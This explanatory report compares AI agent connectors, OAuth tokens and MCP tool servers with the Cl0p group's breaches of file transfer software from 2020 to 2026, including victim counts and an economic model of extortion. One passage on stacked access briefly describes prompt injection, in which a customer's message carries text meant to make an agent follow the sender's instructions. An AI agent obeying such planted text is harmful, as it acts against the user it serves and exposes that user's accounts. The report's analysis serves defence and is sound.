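# Connectors for AI agents as concentrated targets: what the file transfer breaches teach

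## What file transfer hubs and agent connectors have in common

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. To act on someone's mail or records, it needs a connector, which is a link to the outside service together with a stored credential that the service accepts. Organisations use managed file transfer software to exchange payrolls, insurance claims and customer lists with their partners over the internet. Connectors and file transfer software are both hub software, meaning that many organisations' data or credentials pass through them. Between 2020 and 2026, criminals repeatedly broke into file transfer programs and similar software, stealing from anywhere between dozens and thousands of organisations at a time. Whether connectors attract the same kind of attack depends a good deal on who holds which credential.

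### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a customer's recent emails and update that customer's entry in the sales database. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application she types into is called the host. MCP is an open standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, but this figure includes automated downloads, so it is a poor measure of the number of users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* gives a better idea of ordinary use, reporting that Claude's directory has over 950 tool servers and that millions of people use them every day.

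A tool server is a program that gives an agent a list of named actions, such as searching mail or changing a record. The host starts a separate client for each tool server, so here one client handles mail and another handles sales. The model reads the list, picks "search mail" and fills in the customer's name without needing a password. When the employee first connected her mail, she signed in and approved the connection, and the host received an access token, a credential that stands for her approval. Anthropic says it stores the tokens for remote connectors encrypted in a vault it runs, and that its software fetches them when requests need them. The mail client attaches the token to each request it sends to the mail tool server.

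Under the Model Context Protocol specification, that server must refuse any token not meant for it, and it may not pass along the one it received. If the mail provider runs the tool server itself, no further credential is needed. If another company runs it, the server needs its own credential for the mail provider, usually another token that the employee has approved. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found this second arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers that they could test from end to end. They had started from 2,428 servers that use OAuth sign-in and dropped those that needed manual registration, sat behind company controls or failed to respond, so the proportion is more representative of servers open to newcomers than of the rest.

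The mail provider returns the messages, the tool server passes them to the host, and the model writes its summary. The model then calls the sales tool through the other client, with a different token that must permit changes as well as reading. The sales server receives only the email content that the model puts into the update. Under the Model Context Protocol's design, servers should not read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the conversation and combines the results.

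### Tokens, scopes and keys

The system of approvals behind this path is OAuth, a standard older than language model agents. Before OAuth, a program that wanted to act on someone's account usually asked for the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could not shut out one program without shutting out all of them, and a break-in at any one program exposed everything the password protected. In Hardt's example of how OAuth works, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in with a server that the site trusts, and that server gives the printing service an access token with a set scope and lifetime, without revealing her password.

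A token's scope is the list of things it permits. The employee's task requires one customer's emails, but scopes usually name kinds of action, such as reading mail, and seldom single customers. The token can't permit more than she is allowed to do at the outside service. Within that limit, its scope depends largely on whoever built the connector, because Claude requests the scopes that the connector advertises as required. Anthropic notes that if the connector advertises none, Claude uses a published list that may be broader than the connector needs.

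Access tokens tend to expire soon. If the issuing server also grants a refresh token, a program can use it to get new access tokens without another sign-in. Claude does this up to five minutes before expiry. A thief can use a stolen access token only until it expires, but a stolen refresh token may keep working until someone revokes it, which means cancelling it at the service that issued it. For programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, the MCP rules therefore require the issuing server either to replace the refresh token at each use or to tie it to its rightful holder. Anthropic deletes its copy of a token when a user disconnects a connector, but this does not affect a copy that a thief has already taken. The user can revoke access in the outside service's own settings.

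An API key is a cruder credential, a fixed secret that identifies a program and usually stays valid until someone cancels it. Anthropic has a beta feature that lets the owner of an organisation's account enter one key, which Claude then sends with every call by any member. The tool server cannot tell from the key which member is making a call. Other servers require no credential and answer anyone who has the address. Authorization in MCP is optional, though successive revisions of the protocol have tightened the rules for servers that adopt it.

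Where the tool server runs also matters. The host starts a local server on the user's computer, where it takes its credentials from the computer's settings and typically serves one client. A remote server runs on the internet and serves many. To steal from a hundred users of a local server, an attacker would ordinarily have to reach a hundred computers. Zhou and colleagues read Anthropic's recent guidance as moving MCP towards remote servers, with other methods taking over much of the local work.

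| Who | What they hold | What a thief in control of it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Her passwords and signed-in sessions | Whatever she can reach |
| Host | A token or key for each connected tool server | Every tool she has connected, within the scopes granted |
| Tool server run by another company | Tokens or keys for the outside service, often for many customers | Those customers' data at that service |
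| Outside service | The data, and the power to revoke tokens | Everything it stores |

### File transfer, zero-days and extortion

A managed file transfer server must be reachable from the internet so that outside partners can log in. It also collects files from many sources. A payroll company may use one to receive staff lists from hundreds of employers, so a flaw in the program can expose people whose employer has never installed it. This happened to staff at British Airways and the BBC in 2023 because their payroll provider used a program called MOVEit, as Claims Journal reported in *BBC, British Airways Among Big-Name Victims in MOVEit Software Hack* (2023).

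Installing updates promptly does not protect against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the vendor has released a fix. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review by Google's threat analysts, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025. Of these, 43 (48 per cent) were in products made for organisations rather than individual users, the highest share they had recorded. The term describes only when a flaw is first used. A zero-day may be an elementary mistake, and a flaw that was fixed months ago can still do great damage where nobody has installed the fix.

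Attackers have also changed what they do next. Ransomware gangs used to encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key. Many then began to copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Some now skip the encryption, and the *StopRansomware Guide* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats this as a form of extortion in its own right. The gang behind the MOVEit thefts had relied mostly on data theft since 2021, according to CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023). To extort money through encryption, an intruder has to reach the systems an organisation needs to keep working. Data-theft extortion requires a copy of something embarrassing or confidential, which a server that files merely pass through will often have.

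### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration here means that an attacker who succeeds once, by finding a flaw, breaching a service or misleading an agent, gains access to many things. These may be separate copies of a program, the credentials of many customers, or many credentials belonging to one person.

When many organisations install the same program on their own machines, the concentration is in the software. They share any flaw in it, but their data stays separate. An attacker still has to reach every installation but can use the same method each time, and each organisation has to install the fix itself. For agents, the equivalents are popular tool servers and the software kits developers use to build new ones.

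Shared custody means that one service stores many customers' data or credentials. Suppose a connector service has 500 customers, each of whom has linked four accounts. One break-in could yield 2,000 tokens, which would take 500 break-ins to steal from the customers separately. The customers have nothing to patch, and can only revoke their tokens once they learn of the theft. Salesloft, through its Drift chat product, and the connector service Composio both held customers' tokens like this. Opet (2025), head of information security at JPMorganChase, argued more generally in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that reliance on software that suppliers run for their customers had created a serious weakness across the economy. His example in TechRadar's *Largest bank in the world issues stark security warning* is an AI calendar service with tokens to corporate email, which is useful when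 it works properly but gives an attacker who breaks into it access to confidential data. However, a central service can fix a flaw for every customer in one afternoon, and it can afford security measures that a small firm could not. The choice of product also doesn't settle which kind of concentration a customer faces, since MOVEit, as ICAEW (2023) noted, came both as a program to install and as a hosted service.

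The employee's own agent is an example of stacked access, in which one account holds many of one person's credentials. If it is compromised, perhaps only one organisation suffers, but mail, sales records, calendar and code may all be exposed at once. The attacker need not steal a token, because the agent reads what customers write, and a message can contain text meant to make it follow the sender's instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. The barriers between tool servers give limited protection, because the host brings their results together and the agent already has permission to act on them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security sheet from the US National Security Agency, warns that agent systems bring risks which established defences do not adequately address. If that is right, file transfer breaches teach least about stacked access, since a file transfer server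 does not take instructions from the files it carries.

These kinds of concentration occur together too. A host's vault puts many accounts, each with stacked access, in shared custody, and the company that runs the vault also relies on shared software.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Case reports show that an attack happened, how it was done and who was hit, but they are poor evidence of how often such attacks happen. Charrier and colleagues say their own count includes only detected and disclosed cases, and they suspect it is too low for network devices, which seldom run security monitoring software. Criminals who steal data for extortion also have a reason to announce it, while spies have every reason to keep quiet, so published cases will overrepresent extortion.

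Economic theory can explain why an attacker would choose a hub over several separate victims, a question the cases leave open. The explanation rests on assumptions about costs, gains and the number of organisations behind each target. It is only as good as those assumptions, and it shows the direction of an effect more readily than its size.

An internet scan counts the servers exposed on a given date, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Zhou and colleagues took 28,715 candidate addresses from security search engines, sent each a harmless opening message, and kept the 7,973 that answered as live tool servers. A manual check of 100 of these found one error, so the count is fairly reliable, but the value of the servers counted is much less certain. When the researchers examined a random sample of servers that required no credential, most were tests or demonstrations, though one held real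 customer records. Such scans also miss local servers and servers inside company networks.

Researchers can study which protections work by comparing organisations that ran the same vulnerable program, or lost tokens in the same theft, and asking why some lost less. This method is valuable because it uses real attacks by people who wanted the data. But careful organisations tend to be careful in several ways at once. A firm that kept its permissions narrow probably also deleted old files and watched its logs, so researchers may credit the wrong habit.

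Controlled experiments avoid that difficulty. Researchers give the same agent the same tasks and hostile messages, change only its permissions, and count how many attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still finishes. Any difference beyond chance is due to the permissions. But the researchers also choose the tasks and write the attacks, and a real criminal who faces narrower permissions can try something else.

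## Case reports: file transfer breaches, 2020 to 2026

Most of the large thefts from file transfer software since 2020 are attributed to one extortion group, Cl0p. Cl0p is also the name of the group's ransomware, which appeared in 2019, and of its leak site, where it publishes files stolen from organisations that refuse to pay. *Hijacking Data Highways* (2023), by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes the group as Russian-speaking but apparently not linked to the Russian state. An international police operation led to the arrest of six suspected members in June 2021, and the group was less active for a time.

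The table lists seven of the group's campaigns. Oracle E-Business Suite and PTC Windchill are not file transfer programs, but like the others they are often open to the internet and hold confidential material.

| Product | Main use | Class of flaw | First known attack | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion File Transfer Appliance | Sending large files | SQL injection, then three others | Mid-December 2020 | 23 December 2020 for the first flaw |
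| GoAnywhere | Managed file transfer | Unsafe deserialisation | 18 January 2023 | Early February 2023 |
| MOVEit | Managed file transfer | SQL injection | 27 May 2023 | 31 May 2023 |
| Cleo | Managed file transfer | Unrestricted file upload and download | October 2024 | October 2024, then a second fix in December |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | Accounts, orders and staff records | Commands accepted without a login | August 2025, possibly July | October 2025 |
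| Gladinet CentreStack | Sharing company file servers | Access to a configuration file | 27 November 2025 | 29 November 2025 |
| PTC Windchill | Product designs and engineering data | Unsafe deserialisation | Early June 2026 | From 17 June 2026 |

In SQL injection, a program passes a visitor's text to its database, which carries out part of it as a command. Deserialisation turns incoming data back into working objects. It is unsafe when a stranger can supply the data, because the program may run instructions hidden there. Programmers have known about both mistakes for many years. Jack Cable, then an adviser at CISA, told Cybersecurity Dive that people rarely ask what software makers could have done to eliminate such classes of flaw.

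### Accellion, 2020 and 2021

Accellion planned to retire its 20-year-old File Transfer Appliance in April 2021. In *Cyber Criminals Exploit Accellion FTA for Data Theft and Extortion*, Moore, Stark and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the break-ins from the logs of organisations that their security company, Mandiant, had helped. From mid-December 2020, the intruders used SQL injection to install a web shell, a small program that sits on a web server and runs commands sent from outside. The shell listed the stored files with their senders and recipients, let the intruders download the ones they chose, and could then delete its traces from the logs. In several cases the downloads began within hours of the shell's installation.

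The victims heard nothing for weeks, until some of them began to receive emails in late January 2021 threatening to publish their files on Cl0p's site. The first messages went to a few addresses at each organisation. If nobody answered, the senders wrote to many more people from hundreds or thousands of accounts, and at least once they sent a victim's business partners links to the stolen data.

Accellion released its first fix on 23 December 2020, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Accellion File Transfer Appliance*, a joint advisory by authorities in five countries. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2021), the country's central bank, complained that Accellion had failed for five days to tell it of the attacks, or of a patch that would have prevented the theft. KPMG assessed the breach for the bank and found that the tool Accellion used to email warnings had failed to send them, interest.co.nz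 reported. According to KPMG, the bank heard of the fix on 6 January 2021 and installed it within 24 hours. That was two weeks after the fix came out, so the bank's five days presumably count from a different date.

Accellion's statement *Mandiant Identifies Criminal Threat Actor and Mode of Attacks* reports that, of about 300 customers, fewer than 100 were victims and fewer than 25 appeared to have lost significant amounts of data. The company had an interest in a low figure, and it relied on an early review of logs from customers who had asked for help. The web shell could erase entries from such logs. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore put the total at more than 100 organisations.

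Moore and colleagues at Mandiant gave the thieves and the extortionists separate labels, and found too little evidence to attribute either activity to FIN11, the criminal group they associated with Cl0p ransomware. There were strong links to FIN11, since some extortion emails came from accounts it had used and many victims had been its targets before. But FIN11 usually got in through deceptive emails, and Mandiant had never seen it use a zero-day. Two years later, CISA attributed the Accellion thefts to the Cl0p group without any such reservation. Attribution affects what these cases can teach about attackers' choices, because a gang that finds its own flaws may choose its targets differently from one that buys access.

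### GoAnywhere, early 2023

Fortra sold GoAnywhere as a program for customers to install on their own servers and also ran it as a hosted service. Its investigation found that attackers broke into customers' own servers from 18 January 2023 and into the hosted service from 28 January, SecurityWeek reported. Among customers who ran their own servers, those at risk had left the program's administration page open to the internet. iTnews' *Fortra attributes GoAnywhere breach to a zero day vulnerability* names Rio Tinto and Tasmania's education department among the Australian victims.

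Hosted customers and customers with their own servers had very different chances to respond. Fortra noticed suspicious activity on 30 January, shut down the hosted service and ended the intrusion there by the next day, three days after it began. It alerted customers privately on 1 February, according to IT Jungle's *Fortra Completes Postmortem Of GoAnywhere Vulnerability* (2023), and a security journalist made the flaw public a day later. By then, customers with their own servers had been open to attack for two weeks, and each still had to act. Shared custody helped the defenders here because one company could act for every hosted customer. Fortra published its full account, *Summary of the Investigation Related to CVE-2023-0669* (2023), on 17 April, eleven weeks after it noticed the intrusion.

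The usual figure of about 130 victims in ten days comes from Cl0p, and CISA reported it as the group's claim. The FBI and CISA knew of no case in which the intruders had moved from GoAnywhere into the rest of a victim's network. The intruders didn't need to, because the files they wanted were already on the GoAnywhere server.

### MOVEit: two years of preparation

The MOVEit attackers had been preparing for almost two years. In Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023), investigators working for victims reviewed old server logs and found that someone had sent similar commands to MOVEit servers in July 2021, in April 2022 and twice in May 2023. Each time, the commands fetched an identifier unique to one MOVEit customer, which would have let the sender work out whose server had answered.

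In the first round, in July 2021, the commands arrived slowly over 12 days, as if a person were typing them. In the second, on 27 April 2022, they ran for about two hours and took less than 24 seconds at each of two Kroll clients, which suggests a script. A longer run followed on 15 and 16 May 2023, and a short one on 22 May. Kroll concluded with high confidence that a working attack existed by July 2021. If so, the group already had this attack when it targeted GoAnywhere in January 2023, and chose to run the two campaigns one after the other.

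The evidence for early access is good, since the same commands appear in the logs of different organisations. The evidence for who sent them is weaker, because it consists of internet addresses that investigators had linked to Cl0p or that were close to addresses used in the GoAnywhere attack, and criminals rent and share such addresses. The reason the group waited is not known. It may have wanted to finish one round of negotiations before starting another, or it may have had too few people.

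The mass attack on MOVEit servers came on 27 and 28 May 2023, during the US Memorial Day weekend. An automated process used SQL injection to plant a web shell on each server, and SecurityWeek reported that in some cases the attackers took data within minutes. Kroll's *MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method* (2023) reports that in most of the company's cases, the intruders used the web shell to create an account or take over a session, then downloaded the files through MOVEit itself. This looked like ordinary activity on the server. Kroll's *Lessons Learned from 50+ MOVEit IR Investigations*, which summarises later cases, notes that only a handful of organisations detected the theft as it happened.

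Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, warned its customers and released a fix on 31 May, four days after the attack began. Eric Goldstein of CISA said that many organisations installed the fix before attackers reached them, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Progress fixed two other serious flaws on 9 and 15 June, but researchers traced all the thefts to the first flaw.

### MOVEit: victims at second and third hand

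The attack ended within days, but the number of known victims kept rising for a year. The security company Emsisoft kept the most widely used tally, compiled from breach notices, company filings and the names on Cl0p's site. The January 2024 figures come from Cybersecurity Dive, which combined Emsisoft's data with data from the German firm KonBriefing Research. The latest figures are in Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*.

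| Date of count | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2023 | 597 | 39.7 million |
| 23 August 2023 | At least 975 | At least 58 million |
| 1 January 2024 | More than 2,700 | More than 93 million |
| 28 June 2024 | 2,773 | 95.8 million |

The growth came mostly from organisations that had never run MOVEit. Cybersecurity Dive found that 84 per cent of known victims had lost data through a supplier, as the BBC and British Airways did through their payroll company. That is about 2,300 organisations, which leaves at most about 430 that ran the software themselves. The reporters could establish direct break-ins at 100 or more. Each direct break-in therefore exposed between five and 23 other organisations on average.

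A few cases were much larger than the average. The National Student Clearinghouse checks enrolment and degree records for American colleges, and the breach of its server exposed 1,009 of them, more than a third of all known victims. The breach at PBI Research Services, whose clients included pension funds and insurers, exposed at least 63 organisations. Nine of these held data for others, which brought the total from that one server to at least 354. Milliman, an actuarial firm, accounted for more than 200 of them.

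Colorado State University did not use MOVEit directly, but six of its suppliers told it that they had lost its data, among them the Clearinghouse, a pension provider and several insurers. A university spokeswoman said there was no indication that it had more suppliers than other institutions. The university could not have found the problem by checking its own software. Some victims of the breach were three or four contracts away from the compromised server.

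Emsisoft's count of 96 million people includes some more than once, because it cannot match people across stolen files. Three organisations, Maximus, Welltok and Delta Dental of California, account for 28 million of the total. Nearly 79 per cent of the known victims are American, but the true share is probably lower because Emsisoft draws on the breach reports that US states require from companies. Its cost estimate of 15.8 billion dollars is the number of people multiplied by an average of 165 dollars per record from an IBM study, and nobody has measured the actual losses. Nathan Little, whose firm had handled dozens of the incidents, told Insurance Journal: "We may never know the exact detailed number."

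### Why encrypting the stored files did not help

MOVEit's maker advertised compliance with the rules of several regulated industries. The software encrypted its stored files with AES-256, a strong and widely trusted method, but the thieves could still read them.

A file transfer server has to give readable files to the people entitled to them. When a payroll clerk logs in and clicks on a spreadsheet, the web application fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key and sends back the decrypted contents. The application must therefore be able to decrypt any user's files. Team Cymru's *Cl0p Til you Drop* explains that the MOVEit web shell ran inside that application and called the same built-in function to obtain keys. The intruders did not need to break the encryption or take a key elsewhere to decrypt the files.

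Encryption of this kind protects the files on a disk that somebody steals from a data centre or throws away without wiping. It would also protect against an intruder who could copy the stored files but not control the application. The Cl0p group gained control of the application each time, by a different route. Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic for signs of attack, traces this to a design that most file transfer products share, in which the internet-facing application, the keys and the files all sit inside one trust boundary. Whoever controls the application can therefore use the keys and the files.

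Running the web application and the file decryption on separate machines would help only partly. The application would still have to request decrypted files from the second machine, and an intruder who controlled the application could make the same requests. But the second machine could block the release of ten thousand files in an hour, or require proof that a particular user had logged in, and its logs would be out of the intruder's reach.

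Agent connectors have the same problem with credentials. A service that stores tokens in an encrypted vault, as Anthropic does for remote connectors, must still be able to retrieve a usable token whenever an agent makes a request. The encryption protects the tokens if someone steals the vault's contents, but it does little against an attacker who controls the software allowed to open it.

### Cleo, Oracle and CentreStack, 2024 and 2025

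Cleo makes three managed file transfer products, and Team Cymru dates the campaign against them to October 2024. That month, Cleo released a fix for a flaw that let outsiders upload files to a server and download files from it without restriction. In December, the security company Huntress reported that attackers were breaking into servers that already had the fix, and Cleo had to release a second one. Customers who had installed the first fix could reasonably think they were safe, so they had less reason to take their servers offline or search the logs.

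Mandiant reported suspicious traffic to Oracle E-Business Suite on 10 July 2025. Oracle issued patches on 15 July, but they did not fix the flaw that the thieves later used. Attempts continued from a different address, investigators confirmed successful break-ins in August, and extortion emails arrived on 29 September. Oracle released an emergency fix on 4 October. Google, which owns Mandiant, could not determine whether the activity before and after the July patches was connected, so the date of the first attack remains uncertain by about a month.

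Gladinet's CentreStack lets staff reach their company's file servers over the internet. Attackers first broke in on 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving Day in the United States. The logs contain several failed attempts before the successful one, so the attackers seem to have corrected their method as they went. Gladinet released a fix on Saturday 29 November, an unusual day for a software update and so a hint that something was wrong. The published figure of at least 200 servers visible on the internet counts only possible targets. In early January 2026, the IP address used in the attacks was hosting its own CentreStack login page, which Team Cymru interprets as a copy for testing.

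### Windchill, 2026

Manufacturers use PTC's Windchill to manage product designs, parts lists and supplier data, and clothing companies use an add-on called FlexPLM. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in both products in early June 2026. PTC disclosed the flaw on 17 June and released fixes for the various versions over the following weeks. The first known extortion emails arrived on 20 July.

Windchill was a much smaller target than MOVEit or Oracle. *A Chill in the Air*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports fewer than 100 exposed Windchill servers in June, against over 2,000 for MOVEit in 2023 and over 2,700 for Oracle in 2025. (Censys had earlier told Cybersecurity Dive that more than 3,000 MOVEit servers were exposed.) Yet by mid-August Cl0p had named more than 40 organisations. If its list is accurate and each company ran its own server, the group breached at least two in five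 of the Windchill servers Censys could see. For MOVEit, the known direct victims make up at most about one in five. Windchill's owners include aerospace, defence and medical technology companies, so attacking a few servers may have been worth as much effort as attacking many.

Cl0p's list of victims may be partly unreliable. Shell, Philips, Fiserv and GE said they were investigating, and none confirmed a significant breach, according to SecurityWeek's *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*. Cl0p later removed GE's name, perhaps because the company had paid or resumed negotiating. The group also said it had taken between one gigabyte and several terabytes from each company, but some of that data may be worthless or already public.

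Windchill stored credentials as well as designs. The security company ReliaQuest, quoted in SecurityWeek, found that the web shell decrypted every credential in Windchill's key store. So the weakness that had exposed stored files in 2023 exposed stored passwords and keys in 2026, and a thief can use those against other systems long after the owner has repaired Windchill.

### Patterns across ten campaigns

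Eli Woodward wrote Team Cymru's analysis, which he published in August 2026 and updated in October. It covers the seven Cl0p campaigns above and three more against the file transfer program SolarWinds Serv-U, the print manager PaperCut and the IT support tool SysAid. Windchill is still the latest campaign in the October version. Woodward finds that eight of the ten campaigns used zero-days.

Five of the ten campaigns began between October and December. Woodward links this to holidays, when security teams are short of staff, and recommends treating the last quarter as high-risk. The holiday explanation is plausible for MOVEit and CentreStack, which both started on long American weekends, but the statistical evidence for a risky last quarter is weaker. If ten campaigns started at random through the year, five or more would fall in the last quarter about 8 per cent of the time, and five or more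 would fall in the same quarter, whichever it was, about 30 per cent of the time. Woodward's date for the Serv-U attacks, late 2021, is also open to dispute, because Kroll mentions an attempt on that product in July of that year. Using the July date would leave four of the ten campaigns in the last quarter, which is unremarkable.

The first edition of the analysis used intervals of 10 to 14 months between campaigns as a rough guide for forecasting the next one, but Windchill came about seven months after CentreStack. Woodward now advises against treating a quiet period as safe.

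All ten products were breached, which limits what we can learn by comparing them. Woodward attributes Cl0p's success largely to the shared trust boundary, but he also considers that design common to most managed file transfer deployments. If so, the design explains why the thefts were so damaging once the attackers were inside, but not why they chose MOVEit over a competitor built the same way. To answer that, researchers would need to study products that Cl0p examined and left alone, but such cases leave few traces. Kroll could find the early probing of MOVEit only because it had access to unusually old logs. Cl0p may have probed other makers' products too, without anyone keeping logs long enough to notice.

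Attribution has also shifted from case to case. Mandiant at first assigned the MOVEit thefts to a new cluster, as it had with Accellion, while CISA named Cl0p within two weeks. The best technical link between the campaigns is reused hosting. Team Cymru mapped the published attacker addresses to 79 networks, 26 of which appeared in more than one campaign. One address appeared in the GoAnywhere, MOVEit and Windchill attacks, which spanned more than three years. Some of the shared networks belong to large hosting companies with thousands of customers, so the overlap is partly coincidence.

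After the Oracle campaign, a rival group, ShinyHunters, posted working code for an Oracle attack in its own channel, and Oracle later included that code in its list of warning signs. More than one gang may therefore have been able to carry out such an attack. In September 2026, messages attributed to ShinyHunters appeared on Cl0p's leak site, claiming that the group had taken over the site.

The gang's leak site is a main source for most of the victim counts, and it can mislead in either direction. A gang gains by naming a famous company even if it took very little from it, while companies that pay early may never appear. The site's operators also lie. After MOVEit they announced that they had deleted everything taken from governments, cities and police services, but in July 2023 they listed the British and Irish communications regulators as victims, as Emsisoft noted. Emsisoft's method of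 adding legal notices and company filings is better because an organisation has little reason to invent a breach, but it misses countries and companies that do not publish them.

### How victims found out

In several of these campaigns, the first clear sign of a break-in was a message from the thieves. The first extortion emails came about six weeks after the first Accellion thefts, and the July 2026 emails came a similar time after the first Windchill attacks. CISA reported that after the GoAnywhere breach, the group spent several weeks sorting the stolen data, then wrote to senior executives it had probably identified through public research.

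A customer who installed the Windchill fix in June could thus spend a month believing the danger had passed. The fix closed the vulnerability but did nothing about files already stolen. Team Cymru advises organisations to assume they will hear of a theft weeks to months after it happens, and to save their logs before the system overwrites them, since they will need those logs to work out what was taken.

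A delay in telling owners about a theft matters more for credentials than for files, because an owner can still revoke a stolen token but cannot get back a copied spreadsheet.

Unusually, the organisations that ran MOVEit learned of the attack quickly. The software's maker discovered it within days, and in early June 2023 Cl0p claimed responsibility on its website and told MOVEit users to email it. Cl0p had taken data from so many organisations that it later admitted it could not reply to everyone who wrote. Those organisations' customers waited much longer, because each supplier first had to work out whose data it had lost. Welltok, a health care company, disclosed its breach in late October, in a notice covering 34 organisations and 8.5 million people. Maine notified 1.3 million people, almost the state's whole population, in early November, more than five months after the theft.

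## Theory: why attackers choose software that serves many organisations

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many of them careless about security, yet criminals seemed to harm only a small fraction each year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, offered an economic explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Some attacks cost almost the same however many people they hit. Once an attacker has the equipment, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). Other attacks take work on every victim, and most people aren't worth that work. These attacks are profitable only against people worth far more than the average, and the attacker must be able to tell who those people are.

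Herley was writing about individuals. Organisations are worth more to attackers, and one flaw in hub software lets a gang reach many of them. The effort per victim is then close to that of phishing, even though each victim might have justified some individual effort.

### The profit from one wave

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that a criminal business can last only if its average gain exceeds its average cost. The average has to include attempts that fail, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. For one wave of data-theft extortion, this gives:

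profit = N(pv − c) − F

Here N is the number of victim organisations, p is the share that pay, and v is the average payment. The gang's cost per victim, c, covers sorting the files, finding the right executives, writing to them and negotiating. F is the one-off cost of finding or buying the flaw and building the attack.

Of the file transfer campaigns, MOVEit has the fullest public figures. Most come from Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims and belongs to the backup company Veeam. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that the campaign affected 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, directly or through suppliers, and that about 2.5 per cent paid. If there were 2,500 victims, about 62 paid. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), published within two months of the attack, estimated that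 the gang might earn 75 to 100 million dollars. The midpoint of that range, divided by 62 payers, gives an average payment of about 1.4 million dollars.

Nobody outside the gang knows F or c. Coveware uses 500,000 dollars as an example price for a zero-day, and says the Accellion one reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand. For c, 5,000 dollars is simply an assumption. With these values the profit is:

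2,500 × (0.025 × 1,400,000 − 5,000) − 500,000 = 74.5 million dollars

In 2023 Coveware expected the money to come from a few very large payments, which is hard to reconcile with 62 payers. But having fewer payers would hardly change the profit, because the estimate of total takings fixes the product of N, p and v, so each payment would be larger. The result is therefore only as reliable as that early estimate. The formula is more useful for showing what happens when p falls and everything else stays the same.

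| Share who pay | Profit with 2,500 victims | Profit with 100 victims |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $862.0 million | $34.0 million |
| 2.5% | $74.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 1% | $22.0 million | $0.4 million |
| 0.5% | $4.5 million | Loss of $0.3 million |
| 0.1% | Loss of $9.5 million | Loss of $0.9 million |

The gang breaks even when p equals (c + F/N)/v. That is 0.37 per cent for the large wave and 0.71 per cent for the small one, because the large wave spreads the price of the flaw over more victims. This is the economic case for attacking a hub, but it has a limit. Herley calls an attack scalable only if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. Breaking in meets that test, but extortion does not. In the MOVEit example, the gang spends 500,000 dollars on the flaw and 12.5 million on dealing with victims. Cl0p's instruction that MOVEit users should email the gang fits this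 pattern, since it left victims to make first contact and do some of the work.

Cheaper flaws would make more small products worth attacking and large ones more profitable to attack. Coveware's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) reports that AI is changing how vulnerabilities are discovered and shortening the time defenders have to respond. If F fell from 500,000 to 50,000 dollars, an attacker targeting a product with 10 customers would break even if the same share of them paid as is needed now for a product with 100.

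### What falling payment rates do to the argument

Payment rates did fall from Accellion to Oracle, and steeply, on Coveware's estimates.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | Several hundred | No payments recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | No estimate | Among the lowest of any Cl0p campaign |

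These figures come from Coveware's own cases, and its chart compares payments with inquiries. It leaves out organisations that ignored the ransom note and contacted nobody, so the true rates were probably lower. It also leaves out organisations that paid quietly without Coveware's help. The decline is too large for these gaps to explain easily, but some Cleo victims may have paid even though Coveware recorded no payments.

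At first, larger numbers of victims made up for the lower payment rate. If a quarter of 100 Accellion victims paid, that makes 25 payers, compared with about 62 for MOVEit. Cl0p also demanded far more from each MOVEit victim than it had in earlier campaigns. Coveware thinks the data stolen in the Cleo campaign was not very sensitive. Neither low sensitivity nor a clear view of the losses can explain why few Oracle victims even replied. Their data was often sensitive, and they generally could not work out what the thieves had taken. In 2021 those conditions would have favoured payment.

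Coveware's explanation is that victims have learned how little a payment gets them. Paying does not remove the duty to notify regulators and customers, and nobody can check that a gang has deleted its copy of the data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that police found data the LockBit gang had promised to delete when they took it down in February 2024. After the 2026 breach at the software company Klue, someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to hold samples. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes how another gang's chats, leaked in the third quarter of 2026, named victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

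Silent Ransom Group shows that data theft can still be profitable without attacking software that many organisations share. The gang telephones staff at law firms pretending to be IT support, and has sent people into offices to get access to computers. It fits Herley's description of a targeted attacker, who spends effort on each victim and chooses those whose value is visible. Law firms are visible in this way because they publish their partners' names, specialities and phone numbers. Large payments from law firms helped lift the average ransom payment reported by Coveware to 1.9 million dollars in the second quarter of 2026, even though only 15 per cent of victims of data theft alone paid, a record low. That rate rose slightly in the next quarter.

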